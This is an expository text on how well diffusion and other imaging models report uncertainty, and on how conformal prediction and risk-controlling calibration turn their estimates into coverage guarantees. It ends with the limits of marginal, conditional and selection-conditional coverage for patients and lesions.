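Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024), in *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, tested five methods that produce a posterior. They blurred small photographs (96 by 96 pixels), added noise, and had each method reconstruct the original and give a region that should contain it with a stated probability. They repeated this 2,500 times. PSNR, measured in decibels, is higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

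| Method | PSNR | Coverage of 90% regions | Coverage of 99% regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical model with hand-written rules | 30.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Total variation (prefers flat patches) | 31.7 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Small learned model of images | 32.0 | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| Sampling with a learned denoiser | 33.0 | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Diffusion model (DDRM) | 43.0 | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The diffusion model produced by far the most accurate images, but its 90% regions almost never contained the true image. Two of the other methods did well at 90%, but their 99% regions missed the true image about six or seven times as often as they should have.

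The zeros look worse than they are for someone reading one pixel at a time, because each region had to contain the whole image. If the errors in 9,216 pixels were independent, a spread only 5% too small at each pixel would bring the coverage of the whole-image region close to zero, even though the pixel intervals would be nearly right. Still, the result shows that image accuracy is no guide to coverage. *PosteriorBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for scientific problems such as underground flow, where methods could match the observations or the best single answer and still misrepresent the uncertainty.

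### Three coverage studies from 2026

Raj and Esha (2026), in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors*, tested samplers under the most favourable conditions. They simulated a calorimeter, which measures the energy of particles from a collision, with a dead block of 8 by 8 cells. They generated 1,000 true events with the same diffusion model they used to fill the block, so the model's distribution of events was correct by construction and any miscalibration had to come from the sampler.

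The researchers drew 50 samples per event and divided the error in the block's average energy by the spread of the samples. For a calibrated method, this ratio has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two samplers, DDNM and RePaint, came close, with standard deviations of 1.03 and 1.09. DDRM, the method that did so badly on photographs, had a mean of −0.36 and a standard deviation of 1.24. It was overconfident: its spread was too small for its errors. Lowering the setting for how much fresh noise it adds made it much better calibrated, but a user with no ground truth would not have known to do this.

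A model's uncertainty estimates can be miscalibrated even under good conditions. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) also used signals with a known distribution. It tested three common samplers on four problems and found that none was calibrated.

In *Physical-Field Reconstruction from Sparse Observations*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on simulated physics and reconstructed whole fields from noise-free observations at 5% of their points. They trained the conditional version on incomplete observations. They trained the prior-guided version on complete fields, then steered it towards the observations after training. For each target, they took 150 to 250 cases, built 90% intervals from 32 samples per case, and checked them at the unobserved points.

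| Target | Conditional | Prior-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson equation, source | 85.9% | 60.2% |
| Poisson equation, resulting field | 84.9% | 61.2% |
| Fluid flow (Navier–Stokes) | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| Chaotic waves (Kuramoto–Sivashinsky) | 93.9% | 79.1% |

The small number of samples may explain part of the shortfall. With the usual percentile formula, the central 90% of 32 samples contains the truth only about 85% of the time, even if the sampler is perfect. The conditional model may therefore be close to calibrated, but the small number of samples can't account for coverage of 60%. For the chaotic waves, the prior-guided intervals missed the truth more often than the conditional ones even though they were twice as wide.

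Coverage was worst on real measurements. *Diffusion prior for KSTAR equilibrium reconstruction under sensor dropout* (Nam and Seo, 2026) reconstructed the electric current inside the plasma of KSTAR, a South Korean fusion device, from up to 124 magnetic sensor channels. Nam and Seo tested 370 moments from 37 plasma shots, with 0 to 90% of the channels switched off. The reconstructions were typically within about 4% of the reference. But the nominal 95% intervals, built from eight samples and corrected for the small sample size, contained the reference value at only 43 to 48% of pixels, and the nominal 68% intervals contained it at 18 to 21%.

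Nobody can observe the current directly, so the reference was a conventional reconstruction from all the sensors and may itself be wrong. That would only partly explain the diffusion model's errors, because the model was trained on reconstructions of the same kind. Nam and Seo point out that the samples differ only in their random noise. Their spread therefore leaves out errors in the forward model and any mismatch between the training data and the new plasma. The typical error relative to the spread was 1.9 times what it should have been on shots recorded close to the training shots, and 3.5 times on shots further away.

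### What the estimates are good for

An estimate with poor coverage can still show which parts of an image are less reliable than others, which is all a radiologist needs to decide where to look again. In the plasma study, pixels with a larger spread had larger errors, and Zhou and colleagues found that regions of high spread broadly coincided with regions of high error.

The model's own estimates can also adapt to each case. In the calorimeter, DDNM's average spread was 0.497 for crowded collisions and 0.177 for sparser ones, and it was close to calibrated for both. An interval of fixed width would have been too narrow for the crowded collisions or needlessly wide for the sparser ones.

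Developers can also train a model for better coverage. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) did this on three imaging problems, which widened the spread of the samples by 15 to 58%. Individual samples became less accurate, as expected when samples vary more, but their quality hardly changed.

Calibration starts from the model's own estimates. Angelopoulos and colleagues take a rough width for every pixel and multiply all the widths by one factor, λ, which they choose using the calibration set. This can correct widths that are too small overall, but it can't change which pixels have the wider intervals. Thong and colleagues note that calibration also doesn't improve the underlying model. In the plasma study, with all sensors on, the typical error was 3.6 times the samples' spread in the tenth of pixels where the samples agreed most, and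 1.9 times in the tenth where they agreed least. A single factor large enough for the average pixel would therefore leave the intervals too narrow where the samples agreed most.

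## How does calibration turn an estimate into a guarantee?

A calibration set includes the true answer for every case, so a developer can widen a model's intervals until they contain the truth as often as they should. Guaranteeing coverage for the next patient also requires a short argument about rank order, which is easiest to follow when the model predicts only one number per case.

### Ninety-nine patients and one more

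Suppose a model estimates the volume of a tumour from a scan, and the calibration set is 99 patients whose tumours surgeons later measured. If xᵢ is the true volume for patient i and x̂ᵢ is the model's estimate, the size of the error is

sᵢ = |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|.

The developer sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If that error is 4 ml, every new patient gets an interval from 4 ml below the estimate to 4 ml above it, so an estimate of 30 ml becomes 26 to 34 ml. This method is called split conformal prediction, where "split" refers to dividing the data into one part for training and another for calibration.

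The new patient also has an error, which is unknown. Together with the 99 known errors, it makes 100. If the new patient is a typical member of the same population, their error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest. In that case it is no larger than 4 ml and the interval contains the true volume, so the coverage is 90%.

For any n and α, the developer takes the kth smallest error, where

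k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and the probability that the interval contains the truth is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. If no two errors are exactly equal, it is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the intervals are hardly wider than they need to be. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give this proof and credit the coverage theorem to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders.

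The 1 in n + 1 counts the new patient. With 100 calibration cases, taking the 90th smallest error would give a coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, which is slightly below the 90% target, so the formula uses the 91st. With only eight cases, the formula requires a 9th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinitely wide. A finite interval with 90% coverage needs at least nine cases.

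### What the argument assumes

The proof doesn't require an accurate model or errors that follow a bell curve. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, emphasise that the guarantee holds even if the model fits the data extremely poorly. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration set, so its intervals are wide.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but exchangeable cases don't have to be independent. For example, if a hospital shuffles a list of 100 patients and uses the first 99 for calibration, the last patient is exchangeable with the others even though the first 99 names determine who is left.

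The model tends to make smaller errors on its training cases than on new ones, so the two are not exchangeable and the calibration set has to exclude training cases. Exchangeability can also fail if the hospital buys a different scanner after calibration.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and any particular set gives somewhat higher or lower coverage. Vovk first derived the exact distribution of the coverage, which Angelopoulos and Bates give as Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 99 cases and α = 0.1, the mean is 90% and the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. A developer with an unlucky set could end up with 85% coverage and have no way of knowing. With 1,000 cases, the coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, so Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a calibration set of roughly that size.

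### Intervals that vary from case to case

In the tumour example, every patient gets an interval 8 ml wide, whether their scan is clear or barely readable. These intervals satisfy the guarantee, but the doctor can't use them to see which estimates to doubt.

The rank argument works just as well if the developer replaces the error with another score, provided that they fix the formula before looking at the calibration cases. They could divide each error by the model's own estimate u of its likely size:

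sᵢ = |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| / uᵢ.

If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.5, the new interval is x̂ ± 1.5u. A patient with a predicted error u of 2 ml gets ±3 ml, and one with a u of 6 ml gets ±9 ml. Calibration still gives 90% coverage if u is unrelated to the actual error, but the intervals are then wide in the wrong places, so their usefulness depends mostly on how well u predicts the error.

These intervals still extend equally far above and below the prediction, and u tends to be too small when the model learns it from training errors. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) avoids both problems by training the model to predict the two ends of the interval directly.

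The 5% quantile of an unknown number is the value it falls below 5% of the time, and the 95% quantile is the value it falls below 95% of the time. The range between them has 90% coverage. To learn the quantile at level γ, the developer trains the model's output q to minimise the quantile loss (also called the pinball loss):

- γ(x − q) if the true value x is above q
- (1 − γ)(q − x) if it is below.

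At γ = 0.95, the loss penalizes a guess that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the model learns to guess high. Raising q by a tiny step lowers the loss by γ times the step for every case above q and raises it by 1 − γ times the step for every case below q. These changes cancel when a fraction γ of the cases lies below q, which is why the model settles on the γ quantile. At γ = 0.5 the two penalties are equal, and the model learns the median.

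In the earlier two-pixel example, the second pixel was 5 or 8 with equal probability. Its 5% and 95% quantiles are 5 and 8, a tighter interval than the one from the predicted variance, which runs from about 4.0 to 9.0. If only one object in ten has the bright pixel, the median is 5 and the quantiles are still 5 and 8, so the interval extends 3 above the median and not at all below it. If one object in 25 has the bright pixel, the 95% quantile drops to 5 and the interval no longer includes the bright value.

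### Correcting the quantiles

A network only estimates the quantiles, and its estimates can be poor. Romano and colleagues cite earlier work in which intervals from quantile networks, meant to have 95% coverage, had coverage well below 50% for some training settings. Conformalized quantile regression corrects such intervals with the rank argument. If the network predicts a range from lo to hi, the score for a calibration case is

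s = max(lo − x, x − hi).

This is the distance by which the true value falls outside the range, and it is negative when the value is inside. For a range of 0.55 to 0.70, a true value of 0.73 scores 0.03, and a true value of 0.60 scores −0.05. With 99 cases, the developer again takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.01, the developer extends every range by 0.01 at both ends. If it is negative, the original ranges were too wide, and the developer narrows them instead.

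Romano and colleagues tested the method on 11 public datasets, with outcomes such as medical spending, bicycle rentals and the strength of concrete. They randomly split each dataset 20 times, using 40% of the cases for training, 40% for calibration and 20% for testing. The table shows the results for neural networks at a target of 90%. To make interval lengths comparable across datasets, they divided the outcomes in each dataset by their average size.

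| Method | Average length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Same width for every case | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Width scaled by predicted error | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Quantile regression, not calibrated | 1.49 | 88.51% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.05% |

The calibrated quantile intervals were about a third shorter than the fixed ones, with the same coverage. They were also shorter than the uncalibrated ones, even though the uncalibrated networks could train on the calibration cases too. One likely reason is that Romano and colleagues tuned the quantile levels of the calibrated version, while the uncalibrated networks always used 5% and 95%. With random forests instead of neural networks, the uncalibrated intervals were too wide, with 92.6% coverage and an average length of 2.23, compared with 1.41 for the calibrated version.

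The two ends can also have separate corrections, so that the true value is rarely below the interval and rarely above it. This stronger guarantee increased the average interval length for neural networks from 1.40 to 1.58. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) found that the original method typically gave tighter intervals than another way of combining quantile regression and conformal prediction.

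### From one number to a whole image

Calibration has to count each image as one case, because whole images can be exchangeable. The pixels of an image can't be treated as separate cases, since neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together and a pixel in the dark background is not interchangeable with one in the cartilage.

Angelopoulos and colleagues adapted quantile regression to images in 2022. They train a network to predict each pixel's brightness x̂ along with its lower and upper quantiles. The distance from x̂ down to the lower quantile is the lower width, l, and the distance up to the upper quantile is the upper width, u. They then multiply both widths by the same factor λ, so the interval for a pixel runs from

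x̂ − λl to x̂ + λu.

If x̂ = 0.62, l = 0.04 and u = 0.06, then λ = 1.5 gives an interval from 0.56 to 0.71. The same λ applies to every pixel of every image.

Romano and colleagues add the same amount to every interval, which would needlessly widen the interval of a pixel whose value the measurement determines exactly. Multiplying the width by λ instead leaves a zero-width interval unchanged, which is an advantage if the network is right to be certain about that pixel. If the network is wrong, no value of λ can correct the interval.

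To choose λ, the developer tries a value and computes, for each calibration image, the fraction of pixels whose true brightness lies outside the predicted interval. The average of these fractions over the n images is the observed miss rate. It falls as λ grows, because wider intervals miss fewer pixels.

The developer could simply choose the λ with an observed miss rate of exactly 10%. But the true miss rate on future images might be 11%, because the calibration images happened to be slightly easier than average. The method therefore adds a safety margin to the observed miss rate, based on Hoeffding's inequality. This 1963 result limits how far the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. The upper bound on the true miss rate is

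observed miss rate + √(log(1/δ) / (2n)),

where log is the natural logarithm and δ is the probability of an unlucky calibration set that the developer is willing to accept. For any one λ, the true miss rate exceeds this bound with probability at most δ. The developer starts with a very large λ, lowers it in small steps, and stops at the last value before the bound rises above α.

The resulting intervals are a risk-controlling prediction set, which Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, had introduced for a wider class of problems. The guarantee has two levels:

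P(expected miss rate on a new image > α) ≤ δ.

With α = δ = 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance of drawing a calibration set for which the intervals miss at most 10% of pixels, averaged over future images. The guarantee in split conformal prediction also averages over calibration sets, whereas here δ separately limits the chance of drawing a bad one. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes that the images are independent draws from the same distribution, a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability.

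### Why trying many values of λ is safe

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried a grid of 1,000 values of λ in each experiment. Testing that many values and keeping the most attractive one would normally invalidate the statistics, since a few would pass by luck. Bates and colleagues prove that it doesn't here, because the true miss rate never rises as λ grows.

Let λ* be the value at which the true miss rate is exactly α. The procedure fails only if it chooses a λ smaller than λ*. It starts at the largest value and moves down until the bound gets too high, so it has to pass λ* to reach a smaller value. It can pass λ* only if the bound there is below α, which would be wrong because the true miss rate there is α. The probability of this error is at most δ, no matter how many other values the developer tried.

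### How many calibration images are enough?

The safety margin depends heavily on n. For δ = 0.1, log(1/δ) is about 2.30. With 3,474 calibration images, the number in the knee MRI experiment below, the margin is

√(2.30 / 6,948) ≈ 0.018,

so the observed miss rate has to be at most about 0.082 to guarantee 0.1. With 100 images the margin is √(2.30 / 200) ≈ 0.107. This is already more than 0.1, so the bound can't certify α = 0.1 even if the intervals contain every pixel of every calibration image. At least 116 images would be necessary, and then only with no misses at all.

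A tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a smaller margin when the miss rate is far from one half. The table compares the highest observed miss rates that the two forms allow when α = δ = 0.1.

| Calibration images | Simple margin | Highest miss rate allowed, simple form | Highest miss rate allowed, tighter form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.107 | none | 0.042 |
| 3,474 | 0.018 | 0.082 | 0.089 |
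| 25,000 | 0.007 | 0.093 | 0.096 |

With 100 images, the tighter form can certify α = 0.1 only if the intervals miss at most about 4% of the calibration pixels, so they would be wider than necessary.

Both forms have to allow for intervals that miss every pixel in a few images and none in the rest. The fraction of missed pixels usually varies much less between real images. If its standard deviation between images were 0.04, the usual large-sample approximation would give a margin of only 0.005 for 100 images. That approximation isn't a guarantee, and in simulations by Bates and colleagues it sometimes failed when the true miss rate was small. They recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which has a full guarantee and also gets tighter when the fraction varies little between images.

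Their rule of thumb is that a calibration set is large enough when the upper bound is within 10% of the true miss rate. For α = 0.1 this takes about 1,000 cases, and for α = 0.001 about 10,000. Reducing δ has a comparatively small effect. With 3,474 images, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 increases the simple margin from 0.018 to 0.032.

### Cells, knees and a fly's brain

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on three imaging problems, using α = δ = 0.1 and the same U-Net design for each. They used tighter bounds than the simple one, which the microscopy problem needed because it had only 100 calibration images.

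| Experiment | Training images | Calibration images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells | 1,800 | 100 | 100 |
| Knee MRI, fourfold acceleration | 27,993 | 3,474 | 3,474 |
| Fly brain | about 2 million | about 25,000 | about 25,000 |

The cell images show how much each part of a white blood cell delays the light passing through it, which reveals the structure of the almost transparent cell. The standard method computes this delay from four or more photographs under different lighting, and the network had to compute it from two. In the fly experiment, the network sharpened electron microscope images from a resolution of 16 nanometres to 4, which could save months when scanning a whole brain.

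For the cells and knees, they compared four ways of estimating the widths before calibration: the predicted error size and predicted variance from the previous section, quantile regression, and softmax. Softmax treats brightness as a choice between 50 fixed levels and has the network give a probability to each.

All four methods met the 10% limit after calibration, as the theory predicts, so the comparison depended on the intervals themselves. Quantile regression gave the smallest intervals in both experiments. The variance method was hard to train. It didn't converge on the cell images at either learning rate the researchers tried, and it needed rescaled outputs to work on the knee images. Softmax gave nearly every pixel an interval of the same width. Its intervals could only end on one of the 50 levels, and it needed a lot of memory because it stores 50 numbers per pixel. Predicting the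 error size was the closest competitor to quantile regression.

However, smaller intervals aren't always better. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) criticises the common practice of ranking methods by coverage and length alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that intervals with a width of 0.01 would satisfy α = 0.1 if they contained the true value at the easiest 90% of pixels and missed it at all the others. To check for this, they sorted the pixels into four groups by interval width and measured the miss rate in each. Quantile regression had the most even miss rates on the cells. Softmax also looked even on the knees, but only because its widths were so similar that pixels were assigned to groups by random tie-breaking.

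The researchers ran only quantile regression on the fly brain dataset, because it takes up 26 terabytes. The intervals had zero width at every fourth pixel in each direction. The researchers had made the blurred input by keeping only those pixels of the sharp image, so the network could copy their values exactly. The safeguard should work this way, but this case is unusually easy because the input contains exact pixel values, whereas an accelerated MRI scan doesn't record any pixel directly.

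For the knee result, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe selecting slices at random, but each scan contains many slices of the same knee. If slices from one knee ended up in both the training and validation sets, the validation images were easier than a new patient's would be. The miss rate would then be right for more slices from the same collection of knees, but not necessarily for a new patient.

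### Calibrating the quantile level

A single λ widens every interval by the same percentage. Suppose two pixels have the same predicted brightness and the same 95% quantile, 0.70. The 97% quantile is 0.71 for the first pixel and 0.80 for the second, because the second might belong to a bright vessel. If the intervals are too narrow, the second pixel should get most of the extra width, but λ extends both upper ends equally.

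*QUTCC* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) calibrates the quantile level instead. The network takes the level as an extra input. At each training step, the researchers draw a random level between 0 and 1 and apply the quantile loss for that level, so one network learns to produce every quantile of every pixel. The median, produced at level 0.5, serves as the reconstruction.

Calibration starts from levels such as 0.05 and 0.95. The developer measures how often the true values fall below the lower end and above the upper end, then adjusts the two levels separately until each side accounts for at most half of the permitted error. For MRI, the adjusted levels were 0.038 and 0.957. For real microscope noise, the lower level rose to 0.218, which means the original intervals extended too far down. In the example with two pixels, moving the upper level from 0.95 to 0.97 widens one interval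 by 0.01 and the other by 0.10.

The search works only if a higher level always gives a higher brightness, which the network doesn't guarantee. Violations were rare, at most about 3 in 10,000 pixels in any of the five tasks, and removing them didn't noticeably change the results.

QUTCC's published algorithm also has no δ. It lowers the permitted miss rate from α to α − (1 − α)/n before the search. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this allows a miss rate of 9/99, the same as taking the 90th smallest error in split conformal prediction. The guarantee therefore holds on average over calibration sets, with no separate limit on the chance of drawing an unrepresentative one.

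### How much shorter are the intervals?

Ye and colleagues compared QUTCC with the 2022 method on five tasks at α = 0.1, using equally deep networks for both. They also tested a hybrid that takes the 5% and 95% quantiles from QUTCC's network but calibrates them with a single λ. This separates the effect of the network from that of the new calibration. The table lists average interval lengths on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

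| Task | 2022 method | QUTCC's network with a single λ | QUTCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, fourfold acceleration | 0.110 | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| White blood cells | 0.065 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Removing uniform (Gaussian) noise | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| Removing brightness-dependent (Poisson) noise | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Removing real microscope noise | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.036 |

QUTCC had shorter intervals than the 2022 method on all five tasks. The largest reduction, about 15%, was for Poisson noise, which is stronger in bright regions, so the right interval width varies widely across the image. But on that task QUTCC missed 9.3% of pixels and the 2022 method only 4.9%, so part of the difference in length may come from the older method covering more pixels than it needed to.

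On MRI the gain was small, and a radiologist would not notice an interval that is 1% or 2% shorter. In a separate comparison, QUTCC's intervals were shorter by 0.45% at fourfold acceleration, 1.68% at eightfold, 1.24% at twelvefold and 2.78% at sixteenfold. In the main comparison, the gain at fourfold acceleration was 1.2% rather than 0.45%, so differences of this size may depend on the details of a training run. The new calibration doesn't seem to be the source of the MRI gain, because the hybrid with a single λ did slightly better than the full method.

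Ye and colleagues also calibrated the spread of an ensemble of ten networks. The calibrated ensemble had shorter average intervals than QUTCC on four of the five tasks, including MRI, where its average interval length was 0.106. Training the ensemble took about ten times as much computing.

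## What does the guarantee promise, and what does it leave out?

The guarantee limits how many true values fall outside their intervals on average, and those misses can all be in lesions or in one kind of patient. So a radiologist who sees a possible lesion in an image with 90% coverage can't conclude that the lesion's true brightness has a 90% chance of being inside its interval.

### What the 90% averages over

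The methods from the previous section average over different things:

| Method | Averages over | Unlucky calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction, one number per patient | patients | part of the average |
| 2022 method for images | pixels and patients | limited separately by δ |
| QUTCC | pixels and patients | part of the average |

An image of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 pixels, so a miss rate of 10% allows 10,240 misses. A lesion of 20 by 20 pixels takes up 400 pixels, or 0.39% of the image. The intervals could miss every lesion pixel in every image and still reach 90% coverage if they contained the true value at about 90.4% of the other pixels.

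The same can happen to patients. Suppose that a model predicts one number per patient, that 2% of patients have a rare condition, and that the intervals for those patients never contain the true value. If coverage is about 91.8% for everyone else, overall coverage is still 0.98 × 0.918 ≈ 0.90. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because about 20 of 1,000 calibration patients would have the condition, and their large errors would account for about 20 of the roughly 100 misses that the method permits.

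This average over all cases is called marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 mmHg. With 95% marginal coverage, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as those for older patients were right slightly more than 95% of the time. Patients would prefer conditional coverage, which holds for people like them and ideally for each individual.

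The separate limit δ doesn't provide this, because such guarantees still average over the new cases (*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, 2025).

Coverage also doesn't make an interval useful, since an interval from 0 to 1 would always contain a pixel's brightness. Barber and colleagues describe an even less useful method, which gives the whole range with probability 90% and no values otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 90% for every patient, so it satisfies the stronger, conditional guarantee without using the scan.

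### Why no useful method can promise 90% for every patient

Write C(y) for the interval that a method gives for the measurement y, and x for the true value. Conditional coverage means

P(x is in C(y), given y) ≥ 1 − α

for almost every y, where "almost" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. Conformal prediction is distribution-free, which means that its marginal guarantee holds whatever population the cases come from. Ideally, conditional coverage would be distribution-free too.

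*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) and *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) prove that this is impossible with useful intervals. They assume that the method has a finite number of cases, drawn independently from one population, and that its guarantee must hold for every possible population. The results apply to measurements that have zero probability of recurring exactly, which is a reasonable assumption for a noisy scan.

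The proofs compare two populations that the method can't distinguish. Suppose the method has 1,000 cases, and only one patient in a million has a scan that falls in a certain small set of very similar measurements. The chance that any of the 1,000 cases comes from this set is about 0.1%. The second population is identical except that, for these rare scans, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere from −B to B. Intervals for these scans must be at least 1.8B long on average to contain the true value 90% of the time.

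But 99.9% of the time, the 1,000 cases include none of the rare scans and look the same in both populations. The method therefore has to give the long intervals in the first population too, even if the true value there is easy to predict. B can be any number, so no finite length is enough. In Vovk's version, the interval at almost every such measurement is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. This lower bound can't be raised in general, because the empty method above gives the whole range with probability exactly 1 − α.

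Brightness has a limited range, so its intervals can't be infinite, but they still have to be very wide. Vovk proves a corresponding result for predictions with a fixed list of possible answers. The prediction set must contain, on average, at least a fraction 1 − α of the list. For a pixel with 256 levels of grey and α = 0.1, that is an average of at least 230 levels.

This limit comes from having no calibration cases close enough to the new case, not from the null space, so it would apply even to a scanner that recorded every detail.

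The theorems leave room for methods that assume more. If similar measurements go with similar true values, a method can learn from nearby cases, and Lei and Wasserman construct intervals whose conditional coverage approaches the target as the number of cases grows. But the growth can be very slow. Under their conditions, the gap between any method's intervals and the ideal ones shrinks no faster than

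(log n / n)^(1/(d + 2 + 1/β)),

where d is the number of measurements per case and β describes how smooth the distribution of true values is. With β = 1 and one measurement, halving the gap takes about 16 times as many cases, ignoring the logarithm. With ten measurements it takes about 8,000 times as many, and a scan has thousands of measurements. Lei and Wasserman themselves consider their method unsuitable for problems with many dimensions.

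### A promise for every large group

Patients might accept a weaker promise, such as 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least 2% of the population. That guarantee would apply to the patients with the rare condition, but not to groups smaller than 2%.

A simple way to keep this promise is to aim for 99.8% marginal coverage. Even if all the misses fell on one group that made up 2% of cases, its miss rate would be 0.2%/2%, or 10%. In general, if g is the smallest share that a group can have, the method has to reduce its overall miss rate from α to αg. But if the errors follow a bell curve, this nearly doubles the width of the intervals, from 1.64 standard deviations either way at 90% to 3.09 at 99.8%. Split conformal prediction would also need at least 499 calibration cases to give a finite interval, compared with nine for 90%.

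Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do substantially better. If L(p) is the shortest average length with which someone who knew the whole population could reach coverage p, then the average length of any such method is at least the smallest value of

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαg)

for c between 0 and 1. At c = 1 this is the length of the simple solution. Smaller values of c describe methods that give a few patients an empty interval at random and everyone else a longer one, which barely reduces the average length if the errors follow a bell curve.

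The reason is that "every group" includes the 2% of patients whose true values are furthest from the model's predictions. No two patients have exactly the same measurements, so a list of measurements can pick out any set of patients, including this one. The intervals have to contain the truth for 90% of this group too. Nobody knows in advance who is in it, so everyone's interval has to be wide enough to include extreme errors.

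A developer can avoid this by naming a limited collection of groups. Barber and colleagues measure how rich a collection is by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases from which the groups can single out every possible subset. If the groups can do this for almost any 2n + 2 cases, the lower bound above applies again. This result requires the promise to hold for all exchangeable data, which is slightly stronger than requiring it for independent draws. If the VC dimension is much smaller than gn/(log n)², a modified form of split conformal prediction gives intervals close to the best of their kind.

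Groups of "similar scans" can easily be too rich. If similarity means the distance between raw measurements, each group is a ball, and balls in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1. The idealised scanner from earlier takes 25,600 measurements, which gives a VC dimension of 25,601. For a fixed model with 3,474 calibration images, the limit of 2n + 2 is 6,950. A short list of age bands or diagnoses has a VC dimension well below that limit.

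### Looking where the image is striking

Radiologists focus on bright spots, dark spots and anything else unusual, and the model may have invented some of these. Suppose 10,000 patches of tissue contain 100 bright spots, 50 real and 50 invented. If the intervals miss the true value at every invented spot, they fail at half the places the radiologist examines, but these misses affect only 0.5% of all patches.

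Angelopoulos and colleagues warn in their textbook that coverage for "interesting" cases may be far below the nominal rate. In drug discovery, for example, researchers follow up only the most promising compounds. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an earlier analysis by Jin and Candès in which the prediction sets had a nominal miss rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the sets that declared a compound active were wrong.

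Selecting narrow intervals causes the same problem. Jin and Ren note that the original guarantee no longer applies to cases that users pick because their intervals are narrow. A radiologist who relies on structures because their intervals are narrow is making this kind of selection, so the safeguard's original guarantee does not cover those structures.

Jin and Ren aim instead for selection-conditional coverage:

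P(the interval contains the truth, given that the case was selected) ≥ 1 − α.

Their method, JOMI, recalibrates the interval after the selection. For each selected case, it finds the calibration cases that the rule would also have selected if they had swapped places with the new case. It then applies the usual rank argument to the errors of this reference set alone. If software always flags spots brighter than 0.7, for example, the reference set is the calibration spots brighter than 0.7. If it flags the 20 brightest spots among a batch of new patients, the reference set is the calibration spots that would have made the top 20. The rule can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't depend on the order of the calibration cases.

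Jin and Ren tested this on 41,127 compounds from an HIV screening dataset, using a fifth for training and dividing the rest equally between calibration and testing. Ordinary conformal prediction missed too often for the compounds with the lowest predicted activity under one score, and for those with the highest under another. In a regression task, predicting how strongly drugs bind to their targets, its intervals missed far too often for the most promising drug-target pairs. JOMI's coverage was close to or above the intended level throughout, and its intervals were sometimes shorter than the ordinary ones, because selection can also pick out easy cases.

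Other researchers control the false coverage rate, the expected share of selected cases whose intervals miss the truth. *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026) does this for screening thousands of candidates and requires every reported set to be informative. The false coverage rate works less well for one patient at a time, because it counts an empty selection as having no errors. If software flags a spot in one patient in ten and every interval for those spots misses the truth, the false coverage rate is still only 10%. For predictions made over time, *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) cautions that a satisfactory cumulative error rate can hide severe miscalibration at particular moments.

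For scans, the main difficulty is describing the selection. JOMI requires a selection rule that can be applied to the calibration cases, and no formula describes where a radiologist will look. A hospital could have software flag one spot per image, but it would need enough flagged calibration images, and there would be few for rare findings. Selection-conditional coverage is also still an average. If 95% of the flagged spots are real and their intervals contain the truth, coverage among flagged spots will be 95% even if the intervals miss all the invented ones.

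### Calibrating each group separately

The most direct way to extend the guarantee to patients with the rare condition is to calibrate their intervals separately. The developer sorts the calibration cases into categories and bases each new case's interval only on the errors in its own category. The rank argument works within each category as it did for the whole population.

Vovk tested this on the Spambase dataset of genuine email and spam, with 999 messages for calibration, 1,000 for testing and a permitted error rate of 5%. Over eight runs, ordinary calibration had an average error rate of 3.64% for genuine email and 9.06% for spam. With separate calibration for each category, the rates were 5.10% and 5.15%. The categories were the labels that the model had to predict, which works because the method tests each possible label against calibration messages that have that label.

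A hospital faces a similar problem if it doesn't yet know whether a patient has the rare condition. It could calculate one interval as if the patient had it and another as if they didn't, then use the wider one. Coverage would be at least 90% for both groups, but many patients without the condition would get wider intervals than they need.

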